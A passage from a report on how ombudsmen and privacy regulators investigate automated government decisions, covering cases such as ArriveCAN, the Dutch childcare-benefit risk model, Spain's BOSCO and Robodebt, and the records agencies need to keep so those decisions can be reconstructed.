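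Border officers had reviewed these travellers' submissions in a separate program, which made its own assessment and correctly showed the travellers as exempt. The app updated its own field only when an officer changed something. Because the officers saw nothing to correct, the app sent notices that contradicted their decisions.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) describes a complaint from one traveller. The border agency first argued that it had collected the information for the Public Health Agency's use, not its own. The investigators replied that the border agency controlled the app, which had in effect "decided" to send the quarantine notices. They also concluded that the Privacy Act's duty of accuracy covers values that software works out, as well as what people type in. They relied on *Ewert v. Canada*, a 2018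 Supreme Court decision that applied a nearly identical duty in prison law to tools that generate new information about inmates.

The Act demands all reasonable steps, which is less than perfection, and the agency had run more than 1,800 test cases on the new version. It had also issued 177 releases in two and a half years as the emergency rules kept changing. The investigators still found three failures:

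- **Testing.** The agency could not show that returning to a saved form was an unusual thing to do. Since at least April 2022 its help page had included a form for vaccinated travellers whom the app had wrongly told to quarantine, so it knew about the risk.
- **Human involvement.** No official had to confirm a quarantine order before the app sent it.
- **Correction.** The agency took over two weeks to find the error, and almost a month passed before affected travellers received a correction. The error affected only 0.5% of submissions, so routine monitoring would probably have missed it, but the investigators thought the complaints should have raised the alarm within days.

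The second failure is the most useful to other investigators because the office stated what it expected. An identifiable official should take a positive action to record an adverse decision, the system should record what information the official relied on, and nothing should happen to the person until the official has acted. An investigator can check each of these without guessing what the official was thinking.

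It also shows a weakness in ArriveCAN's Algorithmic Impact Assessment. In October 2021 the Public Health Agency rated the app Level II, partly because it expected a border officer to check doubtful cases and any harm to be brief and reversible. Officers did check, but the app's design allowed it to proceed regardless of what they found.

The commissioner's only recommendation was that the agency correct the stored data within six months. The agency refused in February 2023, saying that the border measures had ended, that it no longer used the data and would delete it after two years anyway, and that it had already told the travellers about the mistake. The commissioner's office worried that another government body might still rely on the data, for example to issue a fine. On 30 May 2023, the day the commissioner's special report reached Parliament, the agency said it had corrected the records.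 It had already added 100 tests for the "save" feature and hired more testers.

The commissioner upheld the complaint even though the agency could explain exactly what its software had done. This suggests that being unable to explain itself is not an agency's main risk. A good explanation can also give an investigator all the evidence she needs to find fault.

### Predicting which pupils will drop out

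The software in the Quebec case did use machine learning. In November 2018 a newspaper reported that the Val-des-Cerfs school service centre, a public body that runs schools, had an algorithm for spotting sixth-grade pupils likely to drop out within three years. The province's access to information commission opened an investigation on its own initiative in February 2019. Its analyst exchanged letters with the centre, the commission sent a notice of its likely findings in 2020, and the centre replied twice. The Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec (2022) issued its decision on 9 November 2022, four years after the article.

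The centre had hired the consulting firm Raymond Chabot Grant Thornton to build the tool, which analysed more than 300 types of data from pupils' records. Before handing over the data, the centre removed 80 fields, including names and addresses. The tool produced a spreadsheet listing a risk level and risk factors for each file number. The centre had not yet used the tool to help any pupil, so the decision covers only the development phase.

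The commission first found that the data was still personal information. Anonymisation has to be irreversible. Removing names had made the pupils harder to identify, but the centre could still identify them by matching the file numbers to its own database.

It then found that the centre could reuse the records without consent. Quebec law allows this if the new purpose has a relevant and direct link to the original one, which here was to help pupils succeed. Justifying such reuse is often the hardest part for a body that trains a model on old files.

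It lost on what the tool produced. The centre argued that it had collected nothing and was only making better use of data it already held. The commission disagreed, because a prediction that a child will drop out was not in the raw data and could influence how the school treats that child. Generating the prediction therefore counted as collecting new personal information. This meant that the centre had to:

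- show that it needed the predictions for a legitimate and important objective, and that the intrusion was proportionate;
- tell parents that it was creating them, why, and who would see them;
- protect them, and destroy them once they had served their purpose.

The centre said that it already told parents every month if their child was struggling at school. The commission answered that a report on present difficulties is different from a prediction by an AI system. It ordered the centre to inform the parents of every child whose data had been used to develop the tool, invited it to destroy the spreadsheet, and recommended a privacy impact assessment before the centre used the tool in schools.

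The centre kept the tool, which the commission had not forbidden. The following April, the centre's director general, Racine, was still presenting the project as a way to detect pupils at risk as early as possible, in *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la persévérance scolaire* (2023).

The decision also leaves out how often the predictions were right, which most parents would want to know. The commission reminded the centre that it would have to justify the collection, but did not examine whether the tool was accurate enough to be worth the intrusion. An ombudsman could have asked what would happen to a child whom the tool wrongly flagged or missed.

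### Nationality and childcare benefit

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined an agency's systems in much more depth. The Tax Administration's benefits office, which paid childcare benefit to about 583,000 households, had wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters. The National Ombudsman had already criticised the office's harsh approach in 2017. The authority's 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, addresses the narrower question of how the office had handled information about people's nationality.

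The inquiry began with a tip in April 2017. That July the Tax Administration wrote that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch claimants and did not use nationality to choose whom to check. The inquiry would have ended there if the investigators had accepted this answer. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office admitted that it was not correct, or not entirely complete. By then the authority's inspectors had visited the office. Over the whole inquiry they visited twice, interviewed staff, examined the systems and made four written demands for information. They also obtained eight of the risk model's scorecards, which list the indicators and the points for each.

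The authority found four uses of nationality, and judged each one separately.

| Use of nationality | How the office did it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who qualifies | Fixed rules, with no official involved | Lawful |
| Keeping Dutch citizens' second nationalities | Stored in the benefits system | Unlawful |
| Choosing claims for manual checks | A self-learning risk model | Unlawful and discriminatory |
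| Looking for organised fraud | Database searches by staff | Unlawful and discriminatory |

The authority accepted the fully automated decisions but not the model whose results went to a human reviewer. Nationality can affect whether a foreigner is lawfully resident and so entitled to benefits, and the automated decisions used fixed rules to apply conditions written in law to each person's own circumstances. People could also object and appeal, and the authority saw no need for an official to be involved in every case.

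The risk model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect claims. It gave each new claim or change a score between 0 and 1, based on dozens of indicators such as the distance between home and nursery. Staff checked the highest-scoring claims by hand, which could delay payment, but they could not see why a claim had scored highly. One indicator was whether the claimant was Dutch, and not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high score by itself.

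The authority objected that this indicator measured entitlement poorly. A German registered with a Dutch municipality and a Ghanaian with a valid residence permit could both qualify, but their nationality counted against them in the model. The office could have used a more accurate and less intrusive indicator that combined nationality with registration or residence status, so its use of nationality alone was not necessary. For much the same reason, the authority found no objective justification for treating foreigners differently, which made the indicator discriminatory.

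The original tip was about dual nationality, but the model did not use dual nationality. It counted a Dutch citizen with a second nationality as Dutch. The authority also did not find racial discrimination, because it did not have enough evidence that the office had used nationality to distinguish people by race or ethnic origin, or could have foreseen that effect.

The fraud searches were cruder. In one case in 2014, staff retrieved every Ghanaian national who had claimed childcare benefit since the start of 2013. They wrote in their summary that they had found no link between nationality and abuse. Staff had also requested monthly counts of claims by nationality from July 2013, but an employee had deleted the results, citing data protection rules, so the authority could not establish whether the searches had run every month. Missing records also shortened the period covered by the finding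 on the risk model. The Tax Administration said the indicator dated from 2013, but the authority could confirm it only from March 2016, when the documentation began.

The office had removed the indicator in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors, so the removal did not require a decision that it was unfair. In May 2018 the benefits system held second nationalities for 1.4 million people, and by April 2020 it still held them for only about 370 Dutch citizens. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister, later recalled endorsing the authority's conclusions when sending the report to parliament.

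In November 2021 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million, according to its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). A separate fine of €3.7 million, reported by DutchNews (2022), was for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which included some of the same parents but was not limited to childcare benefit.

### Federal findings in Canada since ArriveCAN

In February 2026 a member of Parliament, Abdelhaq Sari, asked Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, how his office assesses whether human oversight of an AI system is real. Dufresne replied that organisations like his "generally need to catch up" and that his office had developed the ability to understand the technology, but he did not describe a method (House of Commons of Canada, 2026).

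The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's office had already published three conditions in its ArriveCAN finding that would have answered Sari's question quite well (a positive action by an official, a record of what the official relied on, and no consequences until the official has acted). But an official could meet all three by clicking "confirm" after glancing at a summary.

In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to the Standing Committee*, Dufresne (2026) said that organisations should be transparent about using AI and accountable for any decisions it generates about people, such as those about a loan or a job. The AI investigations he mentioned were into companies, including OpenAI and the social media platform X.

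The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's published findings about federal institutions contain little on automated decisions. The Office lists 138 reports and summaries, and none of the ten most recent titles mentions such a decision. They cover topics such as deleted video, refused requests for files and leaked employee data. Even the newer ArriveCAN investigation was about contracting. According to the Office's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada tables in Parliament Special Report on ArriveCAN app* (2026), the investigation found no evidence that anyone had unlawfully used or disclosed the personal information the app collected.

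This doesn't show that federal systems handle data well, because confidentiality rules keep many findings out of public view and people rarely complain about a score they have never seen. The office also does much of its AI work before a system is launched. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada told Parliament in its annual report that it reviewed 181 privacy impact assessments in 2025–26, 31% more than the year before, and advised institutions on projects that included facial recognition and video analysis. Advice before launch can prevent harm, but it doesn't give a refused applicant a finding to rely on.

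### Can a person see and correct a score?

The rent supplement tool gave the man 46 points, a score it worked out from other facts about him. Lawyers call information produced this way, rather than supplied by the person, inferred data. If the score is his personal information, he should be able to ask for it and have mistakes corrected.

The Canadian and Quebec offices both treated such data as personal information. The federal commissioner found that the ArriveCAN field was recorded information about an identifiable person, so the agency had to take reasonable steps to make it accurate. Quebec's commission went further and treated creating a prediction as collecting personal information, so parents had a right to be told. That right matters because people cannot ask to see a score unless they suspect it exists.

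In Canada, complainants may find it easier to enforce access to a score than its proper use, because they can go to the Federal Court only over refused access. If the score is personal information, the man could ask a judge to order the department to reveal his 46 points. The department might still rely on one of the Act's exemptions, especially if the score came from a fraud check.

What he could get corrected depends on the kind of mistake:

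- If an input is wrong, the department can correct it and run the case again.
- If the software misapplied its own rules, as ArriveCAN did, there is a right answer to replace the wrong one.
- If the score is a prediction, there may be no right answer for one person.

Suppose a model gives a girl a 70% chance of leaving school early, and she graduates. The model was not necessarily wrong, because about three in ten pupils with that score would be expected to graduate. Her parents could correct her attendance record, but they couldn't disprove the 70% figure. To test it, an investigator would need to check whether about 70% of hundreds of pupils with similar scores left early, and whether the rate was the same for boys and girls and for children from different backgrounds.

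Even that test becomes unreliable once a school starts using the scores. If teachers help the pupils the model flags, fewer of them will drop out, and an accurate model will look inaccurate. The most reliable evidence comes from predictions nobody acted on. In Val-des-Cerfs, the commission invited the centre to destroy the spreadsheet containing those predictions.

The commission had a good reason, since the file labelled identifiable children as likely dropouts and the centre had finished developing the tool. But an investigator who later wanted to check whether the tool worked would have lost the best evidence. The centre could have met both needs by waiting to see which pupils left school, adding those results to the spreadsheet, and then removing the file numbers and anything else that could identify a child. That would have meant keeping the file securely for several years and telling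 the parents why.

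## What records an investigator needs

Investigators can check an old prediction, or anything else about a decision, only if someone kept a record of it. Complaints often arrive late. Australians have twelve months to complain before the Ombudsman can refuse a case for delay. In that time a department may change its software, correct its data and lose the officer who signed the decision letter. A department can decide what to keep by imagining that it has to reconstruct one decision a year later.

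### One refusal, a year later

Suppose an officer signed the rent supplement refusal on 14 April, and an investigator opens the file the following April. Since the refusal, the department has corrected the man's March income from $4,100 to $2,600 and rewritten its income rule, so that version 4 leaves out back pay. The investigator asks the department to run the case again, and the software gives the man 55 points, which is enough for the supplement.

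She can't conclude much from that, because either change alone would have produced the same score.

| | Income rule, version 3 | Income rule, version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data on the day of the refusal ($4,100, including $1,500 back pay) | 46 | 55 |
| Data today ($2,600) | 55 | 55 |

Only the old data and the old rule together give the 46 points behind the refusal. If the department had kept version 3 but overwritten the income, she would get 55 and might think the software had made a mistake, even though it had applied the rule correctly.

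To reconstruct the decision, she needs six records.

| Record | In this case | What she can't answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their source | $4,100 for March, from his payslip | Was a fact wrong, and where did it come from? |
| Version of the rules or model | Income rule, version 3 | Did the software apply the rules then in force? |
| Output | 46 points, after losing nine for income | Did the letter give the real reason? |
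| What the officer saw | The total only | Could she have noticed the mistake? |
| Any override, and the reason | Available but not used | Did she have a choice? |
| The notice sent | A letter saying he was below the threshold | Did he get reasons, and a way to appeal? |

Records of what an officer saw on screen are easily lost, because software usually builds the screen from live data and keeps no copy. A department can keep each version of the screen layout and the values that filled it in each case, instead of saving an image of every screen. Canada's immigration department deletes its Chinook spreadsheets daily, so applicants have struggled to show what an officer saw.

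A blank in the override record could mean that the officer agreed with the score, that she disagreed but could not override it, or that the system did not record overrides. The department should therefore record both whether she could override the score and whether she did.

An audit trail shows the order of events, so the investigator can check, for example, that the letter went out after the officer decided. It is weaker evidence of how carefully she decided. Opening the file at 10:02 and signing at 10:03 looks bad, but she may have read it the day before.

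### Records about the system

The case record shows what happened to one man, but not whether version 3 was lawful or how many others it affected. For that the investigator needs documents that the department creates once for each version of the system:

- the legal advice, with the question the lawyers answered and the facts they had;
- a table linking each business rule to the words of the statute;
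- the tests, including failed ones and what the department did about them;
- the change history, showing who changed what, when and why;
- error reports and complaints, which show when the department first knew of a problem;
- contracts that give the department and outside investigators access to the vendor's material.

The table linking rules to the statute is probably the most useful of these records and the least common in ordinary software projects. For the income rule, one line might read: "Statute: regular income. Rule: all payments received in the month. Approved by: policy branch. Legal advice: none." An investigator would quickly see that the rule counts all payments, while the statute refers only to regular income.

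Such a table might also have exposed the unlawful cancellations of jobseeker payments in Australia, but only if someone had checked the table for the amended section.

An investigator reading legal advice also needs the question and facts the lawyers were given, because the advice may be correct but describe a different system from the one in use. For example, if the department asked whether its manual could count back pay as income, the answer doesn't settle whether software could refuse people on that basis without an officer seeing the figure.

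### What generative AI adds

Now suppose the department uses a language model to summarise each claim, and the officer reads that the man earns $4,100 a month. Behind that sentence, the department's software took the officer's request, added standing instructions, searched the claim file for relevant passages, and sent everything to the model. The investigator needs a record of each step:

- the prompt, meaning the standing instructions and the officer's own request;
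- the passages the search retrieved, and the documents it searched;
- the exact version of the model;
- the settings, such as the "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word;
- the summary as the model produced it, and as the officer saved it after any editing.

She can use these records to find where the mistake happened. The payslip in the file lists $1,500 as back pay. If the search didn't retrieve the payslip, the model never had that information. If the search did retrieve it and the summary left out the back pay, the model made the mistake. If the instructions asked for "total pay received this month", the model followed them, and the department has to defend the instruction. If the summary mentioned the back pay, the officer either missed it or followed the manual.

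The saved summary is the most important record, because nobody can reliably produce it again. The model's answers can vary a little even at the lowest temperature setting, because of how the vendor's computers process requests. Vendors also replace and withdraw models, so the one that wrote the summary may be unavailable a year later.

If the old model is still available, rerunning it can be worthwhile, although it would not show what the officer read on 14 April. The investigator could submit the same prompt 50 times and count how many summaries leave out the back pay. If 12 do, the tool makes this mistake about a quarter of the time on this file, and the department should have found that in testing. If none do, the original mistake may have been rare, or something in the system may have changed.

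This assumes that the department runs the tool. If an officer pastes the file into a chatbot through her personal account, the department has none of these records and may not know they exist.

### The experts who used AI on funding bids

That problem came up in a case described in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA)* (2026). A Polish company applied unsuccessfully to the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, an EU funding programme for innovative companies, in the round that closed on 8 November 2023. It complained that outside experts had used third-party AI systems when evaluating its bid. It argued that this had made the evaluation unfair and that evaluators needed clearer rules.

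EISMEA, the agency that runs the programme, had already looked into it and found that some evaluators had used AI to edit their reviews and research background information. The company also feared that the evaluators had uploaded its business secrets, and it wanted compensation.

On 4 February 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry into the rules on evaluators' use of AI and how open the agency was about that use. She did not investigate the company's own result, and in her opening letter she accepted that the agency had explained its evaluation clearly and reasonably. She also declined to examine the alleged disclosure of secrets, partly because such bids should not generally contain confidential information unless the applicant marks it.

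She asked for the agency's correspondence with the experts about AI and its internal papers on the complaint. She also sent seven questions that would suit almost any agency whose staff or contractors use chatbots. Among other things, she asked whether anyone had assessed the risks, whether contracts should mention AI, whether evaluators had to disclose using it, and whether the agency ever checked for its use without a complaint.

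The European Commission has a standard briefing for evaluators in Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. Its version history shows that the briefing first mentioned generative AI tools in March 2024, four months after the company's deadline (Horizon Europe, 2025). The December 2025 version forbids evaluators to delegate the evaluation to AI, but lets them use it for side tasks such as collecting background information if they keep the bid confidential. Applicants must disclose which AI tools they used and how. The slide on evaluators' use of AI does not require evaluators to do the same, although their use can decide whether an applicant gets the money.

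The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research through its own panels, published more detailed rules in March 2026. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* lets reviewers use AI to polish their language, but not to summarise a proposal to avoid reading it in full. That ban applies even to a model on the reviewer's own computer, because the ERC objects to delegating the work as well as to leaking the proposal. Reviewers also may not ask AI to generate arguments for them.

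These distinctions are sensible, but a finished review won't show whether an expert observed them. An expert whose review contains a fluent criticism of the company's sales forecast may have written it and asked a chatbot to correct the grammar, or may have asked the chatbot what was wrong with the forecast. Only the prompt would show which. If the expert used a private account, the agency has no copy of the prompt and has to rely on what the expert chooses to disclose.

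On 30 October 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho asked the European Commission to improve how it records the use of AI in evaluating projects for EU funds, and to further strengthen accountability and transparency (*Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation*, 2026).

One easy way to do this would be to add three questions to the review form: which tool the expert used, what for, and whether any part of the bid was entered into it. Experts could lie, but a false answer would be easier to act on than no answer. The office had already asked the Commission for something similar in principle. The International Ombudsman Institute's *European Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability in Commission's use* reports that the office wanted every AI system that supports the Commission's decisions to allow the Commission to give reasons for them, even if the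 law doesn't class the system as high-risk.

### When a prompt is a decision rule

Section 22 of the Official Information Act 1982 gives New Zealanders the right to ask for the internal rules an agency uses to make decisions about people. It was meant to cover the "internal law" that officials keep in manuals, circulars and desk files. In February 2026 an adviser at the New Zealand Ombudsman's office applied this right to AI in a letter to a member of the public. According to the Office of the Ombudsman's *The OIA and algorithm-based decision-making* (2026), agencies may need a clear record of the instructions they have given to an AI and must be ready to give any document containing them to someone the decision affects.

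The letter states the office's general view, not a finding in a case, and an agency could still dispute it. But its reasoning is strong. If a manual tells officers to count all payments in a month as income, applicants can ask to see that instruction, and the department shouldn't be able to withhold it by moving it into a prompt.

A prompt is still a less reliable guide to decisions than a business rule. Software with fixed rules has to apply them, but a language model may fail to follow an instruction or follow it inconsistently. Its output also depends on patterns from its training that no document describes. An applicant who gets the prompt therefore learns what the agency asked for, which may differ from what the model did.

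Section 23 covers that second question, at least in principle. If someone asks within a reasonable time why an agency made a decision about them, the agency must write a statement of the facts it found, the information it relied on and its actual reasons at the time. The Office of the Ombudsman draws practical consequences for two common uses of AI:

- If AI picks out the important facts from a large file, the agency should record which facts it picked and what material it considered.
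- If AI assists an official, the agency should be able to explain what the AI was doing, under what instructions, and how that influenced the decision.

For a fully automated decision, the agency must give the real reasons too. This is easy when the system follows fixed rules, but it may be impossible with a language model, because the reasons the model writes may not be what produced the result. An agency that takes section 23 seriously might therefore decide not to let a language model make such decisions.

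The letter also puts the burden of proof on the agency. If the agency's records are incomplete or it can't explain what it did, the New Zealand Ombudsman may not accept that the decision was sound. The NSW Ombudsman was more lenient when Revenue NSW's approval records didn't show whether officials had really been satisfied, and didn't go as far as calling those orders unlawful. An agency would gain much less from keeping poor records under the New Zealand approach.

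New Zealand's Public Records Act requires agencies to keep full and accurate records, including records of work they contract out, and forbids them to dispose of public records without the Chief Archivist's authority.

### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates this more directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits. Three of its articles matter most to investigators, and they are described here as the EU adopted them in 2024.

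| Article | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their life |
| 26 | Organisations using them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| 77 | National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation kept under the Act when they need it for their work |

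Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help identify risks and monitor how the system is working, but it lists particular fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. A benefits system could log every score and still have no record of what the officer saw.

Six months is also only half the time an Australian has to complain to the Ombudsman. The six months is a minimum, and the Act requires a period suited to the system's purpose, so a European agency could hardly justify deleting logs while people could still appeal. The vendor has to keep the system's technical documentation for much longer, ten years. An investigator who arrives after two years might therefore find records of how the system was designed but none of how it treated the complainant.

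Under Article 77, each member state lists the bodies that can obtain documentation, and these can include ombudsmen. If the documentation isn't enough to show whether a breach occurred, a listed body can ask the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, to organise a technical test of the system. Most ombudsmen can already demand an agency's papers, so they gain more from the test and the vendor's documentation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed routing document requests through the market surveillance authority, so an office should check the amended wording before it writes directly to an agency or vendor.

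The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for checks on organisations using AI. An investigator in late 2026 therefore can't treat a missing log as a breach of these rules, though it may breach national law on records or data protection.

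The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which is a bigger gap. The Finnish tax system, Robodebt and the automated garnishee orders in New South Wales before 2018 would probably all have fallen outside the definition. If a country's only logging duty is in the AI Act, that duty may not cover the systems that ombudsmen have most often found unlawful.

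### Spain's BOSCO ruling

BOSCO is one of these fixed-rule systems. Spanish electricity companies use it to check whether a customer meets the conditions set by decree for the *bono social*, a discount for vulnerable households. In 2018 Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked the ministry for the software's specification, test results and source code.

In February 2019, the Council for Transparency and Good Governance, which handles complaints about access to information, ordered the ministry to give Civio the specification, the test results and anything else that explained how BOSCO worked. It let the ministry withhold the code as intellectual property, according to Spain's supreme court (Tribunal Supremo, 2025).

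The ministry handed over two documents, one describing what the BOSCO program did and how, and the other listing the situations an applicant might be in and how the algorithm would respond to each. The first court to hear the case thought these were enough to see how BOSCO worked and whether it worked correctly. It also accepted that releasing the code would help attackers find undiscovered weaknesses and reach databases recording, for example, who had a disability or had suffered gender-based violence. A higher court agreed in April 2024.

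The first court was too optimistic about what the documents could show. A specification describes what the developers meant to build, and a list of expected responses can't show that the program gives them. The ArriveCAN app, for example, skipped a calculation when travellers returned to a saved form, which nobody had intended. Civio told the court that BOSCO had wrongly refused widows and asked large families for a consent that the law didn't require. Civio wanted the code so it could check for other errors.

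The supreme court ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025. The official summary in Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025) describes access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against public bodies. Civio (2025), which is hardly neutral about its own victory, gives the court's main reasons in *Civio pulls back the curtain on public algorithms*:

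- BOSCO decides automatically and gives no reasons, and one error in it can deny the discount to thousands of people.
- The ministry owned the software and wasn't selling it, and it never explained how disclosure would harm it.
- Developers can generally foresee the security risks and design for them, and outside scrutiny may reveal weaknesses they missed.
- No independent authority was checking that such software worked properly.

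Judges have to weigh the actual risks in each case and may not accept a general claim about security or intellectual property. The court didn't say that every agency must publish all its code. Jesús A. Tahirí Moreno (2025) argues in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública* that the judgment gets a basic fact about access to the code wrong.

Even with the code, a widow whose application was refused would need the data BOSCO held about her and proof of which version ran on the day of the decision. The code would be even less useful if BOSCO were a machine-learning model, because such a model's behavior depends mostly on values it learned in training. She would also need reasons for the refusal, which Quintana (2026), the judge who wrote the ruling, later described as a substantive requirement for automated administrative decisions.

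### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Many arguments against publishing code are much weaker when an ombudsman asks for it, because she can read it in confidence and publish only her conclusions. The European Ombudsman promised not to disclose documents that EISMEA marked confidential unless EISMEA agreed. New Zealand's Ombudsman can obtain information from people who are otherwise bound to secrecy. Security can still be a reason to inspect a system on the agency's premises instead of taking a copy, but it is rarely a reason to refuse inspection.

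Trade secrets are harder to obtain, because an agency can't hand over what its vendor never gave it. The contract therefore has to guarantee access from the start, as Canada's directive requires. In a 2025 ruling on credit scoring, the EU's highest court held that people are entitled to understandable information about the logic of an automated decision. According to *La información sobre la lógica aplicada en el credit scoring automatizado*, a company can't withhold this information just by citing commercial secrecy. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information.

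Privacy is the best argument for keeping less information. A full record of the rent supplement decision contains the man's income, his payslip and perhaps a summary of his medical history, and every extra copy could be stolen. But deletion can also protect the agency, as it did in the Dutch childcare benefit case, where missing records limited what the authority could establish.

The department could reasonably keep each case record until the time for complaints and appeals has passed, and stop any deletion as soon as someone complains. Those records may have been deleted by the time an own-motion investigation opens five years later, so the department could also keep a random sample of cases for longer, with names removed. Records about the system, such as old business rules and test results, contain little personal information, so there is no good privacy reason to delete them.

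### The cost of keeping records

Storage is the smallest expense in keeping these records. If the record of a fixed-rule case takes up 10 kilobytes, a department that decides 100,000 claims a year needs about one gigabyte of storage for each year's records. If the cases involve a language model and each record takes up five megabytes, the department needs 500 gigabytes, which is still cheap to store but costs more to secure and search.

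Staff time costs more. If officers override 5% of those 100,000 scores and spend two minutes explaining each override, the explanations will take about 167 hours a year, or roughly a month's work for one person. That seems a modest amount of work for a list of the cases in which experienced staff thought the software was wrong.

The larger problem is that officers have an incentive to agree with the software if they have to write a reason when they disagree but only click a button when they agree. The department could also ask for a short reason in a random sample of agreements and for every refusal above a certain sum.

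The cost objection is strongest for old systems. Adding a proper audit trail to software from the 1990s may mean rebuilding it, and a department that plans to replace the software in two years could fairly decline. The department can still save a dated copy of the rules whenever they change, and keep the full record by hand for a few dozen cases a month.

A log can record millions of events and still be of little use if it doesn't link the payslip, the rule and the letter for a single applicant. To test its records, a department could pick ten decisions at random from the previous year and ask staff who didn't work on them to reconstruct each one. If they can reconstruct the scores but not the screens in eight of the ten cases, the department knows it needs better records of the screens. The exercise would take perhaps a week.

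## Whether recommendations without penalties change anything

Suppose the department's records are complete, the investigator reconstructs the rent supplement refusal, and she finds that the department got it wrong. In most countries she can still only ask the department to put it right. The case for giving her no stronger power rests on four claims:

- Agencies are more open with an office that can't punish them.
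- An ombudsman can criticise conduct that is lawful but unfair, whereas a penalty needs a breach of an existing rule.
- Publicity and Parliament put enough pressure on an agency that refuses.
- A fine on a public body comes out of public funds, so taxpayers bear the cost and the officials responsible don't.

Recommendations without penalties sometimes work as intended. Canada's border agency refused to correct the ArriveCAN records in February 2023, but announced the correction on the day the Privacy Commissioner's report reached Parliament. The main case against relying on recommendations is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which continued for more than two years after the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated it in 2017.

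### What officials kept from the Ombudsman

Robodebt's fixed-rule software compared the income that people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare payment service, with annual figures from the tax office. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and received benefits for the other half. Her annual figure from the tax office would be $26,000. The software would spread that evenly over 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight when she was claiming benefits. It would then calculate a debt that she didn't owe. According to The Canberra Times, the scheme wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

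Many people complained, and on 10 January 2017 the Ombudsman's office opened an own-motion investigation. It asked the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, for documents, including legal advice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) describes this as a request under section 8 of the Ombudsman Act, which governs how the office conducts investigations. The power to compel evidence, including legal advice, is in section 9.

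The office did not get everything it asked for. The New Daily's *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman* (2023) reports evidence that the department held back documents flagging the scheme's potential illegality. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, also had relevant legal advice from 2014. Nine years after the Ombudsman's investigation, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) examined why the office had not received that advice. Its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concluded that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or attempted to, by leaving the 2014 advice out of the response to the first request and by making statements in response to the second that she knew were misleading.

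The NACC called this corrupt conduct but did not refer it for prosecution. According to Canberra Daily, the commission said there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence, and that key admissions made during its own investigation could not be used in criminal proceedings. The Ombudsman Act's protection for officials who answer a section 9 notice similarly makes it easier to find out what happened but harder to punish anyone for it.

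So the absence of penalties did not make these officials candid, though penalties might not have either. The Dutch Tax Administration also gave a wrong answer about second nationalities, to an authority that later fined the finance minister. Visiting the benefits office and examining its systems, instead of relying on letters, helped the Dutch investigators.

### A report that helped the scheme continue

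The missing documents only partly excuse the Ombudsman's office. Richard Glenn, who was acting Ombudsman from January to April 2017, told the royal commission that he had doubts about the department's legal advice even without those documents. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports his view that he should have referred the department to a tribunal. A draft of his report questioned whether the scheme was legal, but the published version left those questions out and criticised other flaws, without saying whether the debts were lawful.

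Glenn's explanation was that his staff were concerned but could not reach a firm contrary view, so he chose not to comment on legality. The royal commission did not accept that this justified silence. It found at least seven reasons to doubt that the scheme was legal, one of which was that Glenn's own staff were unconvinced by the advice from Social Services. As The Canberra Times reported, the commission thought he had several options:

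- He could have considered asking the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own legal practice, for advice.
- He could have formally recommended that Human Services get advice from an outside lawyer.
- If neither settled the question, he could have kept the draft's wording and told the public that it was open.

The commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good". By not commenting, the report gave Robodebt "a veneer of legitimacy" and helped its defenders deflect criticism from advocacy groups, journalists and political opponents.

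An independent office had investigated the scheme and had not called it unlawful, so the publicity helped the government. This weakens the argument that publicity can replace a penalty. The ombudsman's power to criticise unfairness as well as illegality is valuable, but it also allows an office to fill a report with lesser faults and avoid the most important question. Here that question was whether the debts were lawful, which a court would have had to answer if asked.

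Robodebt is weaker evidence that agencies ignore recommendations. The Ombudsman did not recommend that the government stop using income averaging, so nobody can know whether it would have refused. Giving the Ombudsman the power to impose fines would not have helped much, because the office would first have had to find a breach. It might have helped indirectly, since an office that expects to defend its orders in court has more reason to get proper legal advice.

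In April 2019 the office published a second report on Robodebt, on how the agency had implemented its 2017 recommendations. The agency could have implemented all of them and still been running an unlawful scheme. The government paused the programme in November 2019 and ended it in 2020, after the Federal Court had found it unlawful in late 2019, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Litigation led to the end of the scheme and later to a $1.2 billion settlement between the government and the people affected, neither of which the Ombudsman's two reports had achieved.

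### The powers added since

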